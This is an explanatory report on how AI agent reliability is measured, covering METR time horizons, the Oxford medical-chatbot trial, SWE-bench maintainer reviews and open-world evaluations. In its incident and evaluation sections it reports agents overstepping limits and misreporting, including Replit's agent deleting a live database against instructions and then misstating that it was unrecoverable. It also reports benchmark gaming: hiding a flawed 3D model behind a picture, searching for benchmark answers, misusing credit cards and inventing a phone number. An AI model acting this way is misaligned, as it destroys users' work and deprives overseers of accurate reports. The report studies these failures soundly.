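chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A small b means a wide gap between the two horizons.

The table gives METR's original pair of estimates for each of three models from 2025. A forum user, tdko, reported the pairs for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the third.

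| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

The tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 completes four times in five are less than a tenth as long as those it completes half the time. Over these seven months, the 50 percent horizon tripled, while the 80 percent horizon grew by about a third. According to the fitted curves, GPT-5 had an 80 percent chance of completing a 25-minute task, and Claude Opus 4.5 had an 81 percent chance. For a task of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the chance was 50 percent for GPT-5 and 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

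Part of this pattern may come from fitting one curve to both short and long tasks. Unexpected successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which can hold down the 80 percent horizon even if the agent has improved on short tasks. The estimates are also imprecise. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. Over a longer period, METR finds very similar trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons.

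Critics have objected to the choice of a 50 percent success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a chart with so low a threshold doesn't measure reliable performance, and asks for figures at 95 or 99 percent. METR replies that a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the existing curves to 99 percent gives estimates too fragile to believe, about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5, even though Claude Opus 4.5 is the better model.

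An agent with an average success rate of about 50 percent can still be quite predictable. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency on those tasks would be at least 0.67. A user who could learn to recognise the tasks on which it always succeeds could depend on it for those.

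By early 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading models. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

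*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment that METR published on 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it is 50 percent, a week is 40 hours, and the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is still within the range in the table, the 80 percent horizon would be about four to nine hours.

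These horizons apply to tasks that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the related criticism that few of the original tasks penalize a single mistake. By contrast, if a refund agent pays the wrong account, the money may never be recovered.

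The figures are lower for real work. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The two horizons measure different things, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work in a company draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the existing code.

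### Whether capability brings reliability

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different patterns, and one of them may do much worse when a customer changes the wording of a request. Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that this would be unnecessary for a perfect agent, because an agent that is always right is also consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims to be certain. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and will probably remain so even as they become more capable, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

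The point about harder benchmarks is weaker for an agent with a fixed job. A shop's refund requests don't get harder when models improve. If the agent's accuracy on them rises from 80 to 99 percent, its lowest possible outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.96, even if no one has worked on consistency. METR's results also partly support the objection. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The 80 percent horizon has grown over the long run, which means that newer models succeed more often on tasks of a given length.

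Greater capability makes a model more reliable in one sense: it succeeds repeatedly on tasks that have become easy for it. The Princeton results show that other kinds of reliability don't automatically follow. On GAIA, models became more accurate without getting better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and several still had trouble with paraphrases. A high success rate also doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures. At 99 percent accuracy, the shop still gets ten wrong refunds in every thousand, and it loses far more if the agent sends £4,000 for the kettle than if it sends £41.

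An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely use coding assistants despite their mistakes, because the programmers review the code first. The researchers recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. An agent that gets 90 percent of refunds right and fails unpredictably on the rest could draft decisions for a clerk to review, but it shouldn't yet issue refunds on its own.

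## Comparing test scores with performance in use

A refund agent could reach a shop's minimum scores for consistency and safety and still do badly with real customers, whose messages don't read like test questions. To find out whether this is happening, the shop needs evidence from use. The table lists four kinds and how to collect each.

| Evidence | How the shop would collect it | What it can show | Main weakness |
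|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Send customers at random to the agent or to a clerk | Whether the agent causes better or worse results | Takes so long that the model may be out of date |
| Expert review | Have experienced clerks judge finished decisions without knowing who made them | Whether the work meets a professional standard | Experts disagree with one another |
| Operating record | Count wrong refunds and divide by the number of requests | How often failures happen | Means little without a fair comparison |
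| Incident report | Describe one wrong refund in detail | How a failure can happen | Gives no failure rate |

Random assignment matters because customers who choose the agent may have simpler requests than those who insist on a person. The agent could then look better than the clerks even if it were worse at every kind of request.

Incident reports don't show how often an agent fails because they leave out how many requests it has handled. Reporters also hear about only some mistakes, mostly dramatic ones.

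### The Oxford trial of medical advice

A model's ability to produce the right answer doesn't help people who can't get that answer from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Bean, of the University of Oxford, also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each, they agreed on the best of five responses, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

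The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the best response 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the best response less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the best response about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which works out to a rate of roughly 47 percent.

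In about three conversations out of ten, the model never mentioned a relevant condition. When it did mention one, participants often left it out of their answer.

| Group | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in the conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
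| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Missing information explains part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. The second loss occurred because participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 percent of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39 percent were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

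The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA dataset, to see whether the scores would have predicted these results. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got that scenario right.

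Replacing the participants with language models that played patients didn't work much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people. In scenarios where the simulated patients' choice of response was 10 points more accurate, real people's was only 2 to 3 points more accurate. The two groups' accuracy in naming conditions showed no visible relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios, but they are a reason for caution about τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. A simulated customer may state the order number and the problem more clearly than a real one would.

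The participants weren't ill and the conditions were common, so the trial doesn't show how frightened patients or people with rare diseases would fare. The models also date from 2024. Two later studies tested newer systems, but on written cases. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the product underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the exam-like format caused some of the errors. Newer models were 6.4 points more accurate when they received messages written in the style of a patient. Neither study measured what people do with the advice, so they don't show whether newer models would do better in the Oxford trial.

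### Experts judging finished work

Code is useful for comparing automatic scores with expert judgement because software projects already have experts who decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problem reports from open-source projects. For each report, a model writes a code change, which passes if it satisfies a set of automated tests.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers to review 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, written by AI. Maintainers decide which PRs to merge, or accept, into a project. These four worked on three of the projects in the benchmark and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent of them.

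METR divided the models' results by this figure. If maintainers accept a model's changes for 34 percent of the problems, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 percent. After the adjustment, maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower on average than the automated ones, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the problem.

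METR didn't include the uncertainty in the 68 percent figure in its margins of error. With 47 changes, the true rate could be from about 55 to 81 percent. Even at 55 percent, the average gap would be more than 15 points, so the main finding holds. However, the models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

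Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution can fail. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem. Some newer benchmarks avoid both errors by asking whether a maintainer would accept the change. On one of these, FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

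Office work is harder to grade because a report can be partly right. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark of 91 tasks from four projects, each lasting several weeks, in areas such as data science and corporate strategy. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey wrote the tasks. A model has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, including thousands of emails and chat messages that sometimes contradict each other. It must then produce a document such as a financial model or a board presentation, which language models check against a list of criteria.

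In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3 percent of the tasks. This is a strict standard. A model that met each of 20 criteria 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 20 only 12 percent of the time. But on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met more than half of the criteria, so many of Claude Fable 5's failures were not near misses. Weaker models often failed to submit anything usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement, sometimes one that appeared only in the files.

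Newer models have since moved well ahead. AA-Briefcase ranks models by an Elo rating, which combines the criteria they meet with head-to-head comparisons of their work. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put that model 146 points above Claude Fable 5. By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 158 points above Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard. These ratings don't show how many tasks the models now get completely right.

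The Remote Labor Index is a collection of real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. People still do the grading, judging whether a client would accept the AI system's work as at least equal to a professional's. In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 16 percent in the update that the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in July.

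The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI agent. The agent's verdicts were accurate on average for the older models used to adjust it, but it accepted too much of the newer models' work. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and hid the flaws with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

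The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. If AA-Briefcase's graders have the same weakness, its ranking is more trustworthy than its pass rates, and the 3 percent may be too high. But its criteria are yes-or-no questions, which are probably easier to grade than the overall quality of a design.

### Two incidents and Waymo's record

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, as Fortune reported in *AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database in 'catastrophic failure'* (2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that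 the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The incident shows that an agent can violate an instruction in its prompt and can give a wrong account of the damage it has done. Both are reasons for the shop to rely on a payment tool that rejects excessive refunds. The incident doesn't show how often Replit's agent deletes databases.

New York City's chatbot for business owners gave illegal advice when The Markup, a news organisation, tested it for *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot said that landlords didn't have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three, with a few exceptions. The reporters chose which questions to ask, so their findings don't give an error rate either. A landlord who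 believed the chatbot could turn away a tenant illegally without either of them ever learning that the advice was wrong.

Waymo's driverless taxis, by contrast, have an operating record long enough for a crash rate to be calculated. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it counts as comparable.

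The same article describes failures that this figure leaves out. Several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. It says there were no collisions or injuries, so these events wouldn't change its injury rate. A car can be much safer than people on average and still do something in an unusual situation that hardly any human driver would do.

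The driverless cars' record over 270 million miles is good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. If driverless cars were just as deadly, they would still have about a 7 percent chance of driving that far without a death.

### Why a good score may not carry over

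These cases point to four causes, and each calls for a different change to the test.

| Cause | Case | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks are unlike real ones | AA-Briefcase, where the facts are scattered over many files | Use real projects with their clutter |
| Users leave out information | The Oxford trial | Test with people |
| The success criteria are too narrow | SWE-bench changes that maintainers rejected | Review the whole result and how the agent got there |
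| Failures are rare but costly | Replit's deleted database | Test many different situations and limit what the agent can do |

Most benchmarks put everything a model needs into the question, but in AA-Briefcase some of the facts are in separate files. The better models met about 55 percent of the criteria that depended only on the task description, and only about 40 percent of those that required five or more files. The New York chatbot may have had a similar problem, because a model could do well on a general test of legal knowledge without knowing the city's rule on cash.

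Better system design can partly solve the problem of users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter. A benchmark whose questions all include the information needed to answer them gives developers no reason to teach a model to ask for more. The shop could start by testing its agent on real messages from past customers, including vague ones, and checking what the agent asks for.

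Narrow scoring criteria can hide bad behaviour as well as bad work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) used language models to search the logs of agents taking benchmarks. Some agents had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks, and others had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Some of these runs would count as successes if only the final answer were scored.

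Even a realistic test with good criteria can miss rare failures. Suppose the refund agent saves the shop £2 of staff time per request, but once in 10,000 requests it makes an error that costs £50,000. The error costs an average of £5 per request, so the shop loses an average of £3 per request by using the agent. Yet a test of 300 requests would have a 97 percent chance of missing the error. Replit's separation of databases was a sensible response because it limits the damage even if nobody knows the failure rate.

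### Where high scores did carry over

Coding ability has carried over well from benchmarks to real projects, at least where the goal is clear and the agent can check its own progress. Agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, and it could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Anthropic has also used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, which led to fixes. Critics of the compiler noted that it fell well short of professional quality, which was not part of the stated goal.

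Both examples come from a survey in Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argue that benchmarks can understate what agents can do as well as overstate it. An agent that is able to do a task may fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human, or because the test's budget is too small. They propose adding a different kind of test, the open-world evaluation, and describe it by five features:

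- The agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks, so researchers can study each closely.
- People may step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Researchers judge the agent mainly by reading its logs, not by a single score.

An evaluation needn't have all five. The compiler project counts as one although the agents worked in isolation from the internet.

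For their own first evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The programming was easy, and the team was more interested in paperwork such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent finished and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had.

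The logs show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, which the successful result didn't reveal. It had asked the researchers for help on another occasion. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. Running the agent cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, until the agent found a cheaper way to check without being asked.

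One success shows that an agent can do a task, but is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. If an agent succeeds on its only try, we can conclude with the usual 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is at least 5 percent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. They recommend that researchers state exactly which ability they are testing, do practice runs, watch the agent as it works, and publish the costs, the logs and every human intervention.

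In their next evaluation, coding skill was not enough to produce acceptable research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

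The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those the human experts made later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, kept to approaches that weren't working, and stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. In the terms used for self-monitoring, they failed to correct errors even after reviewers had pointed them out.

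Repeating one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same result, so the failures weren't limited to one model. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have invited other experts to judge the one paper they could release. They also plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.
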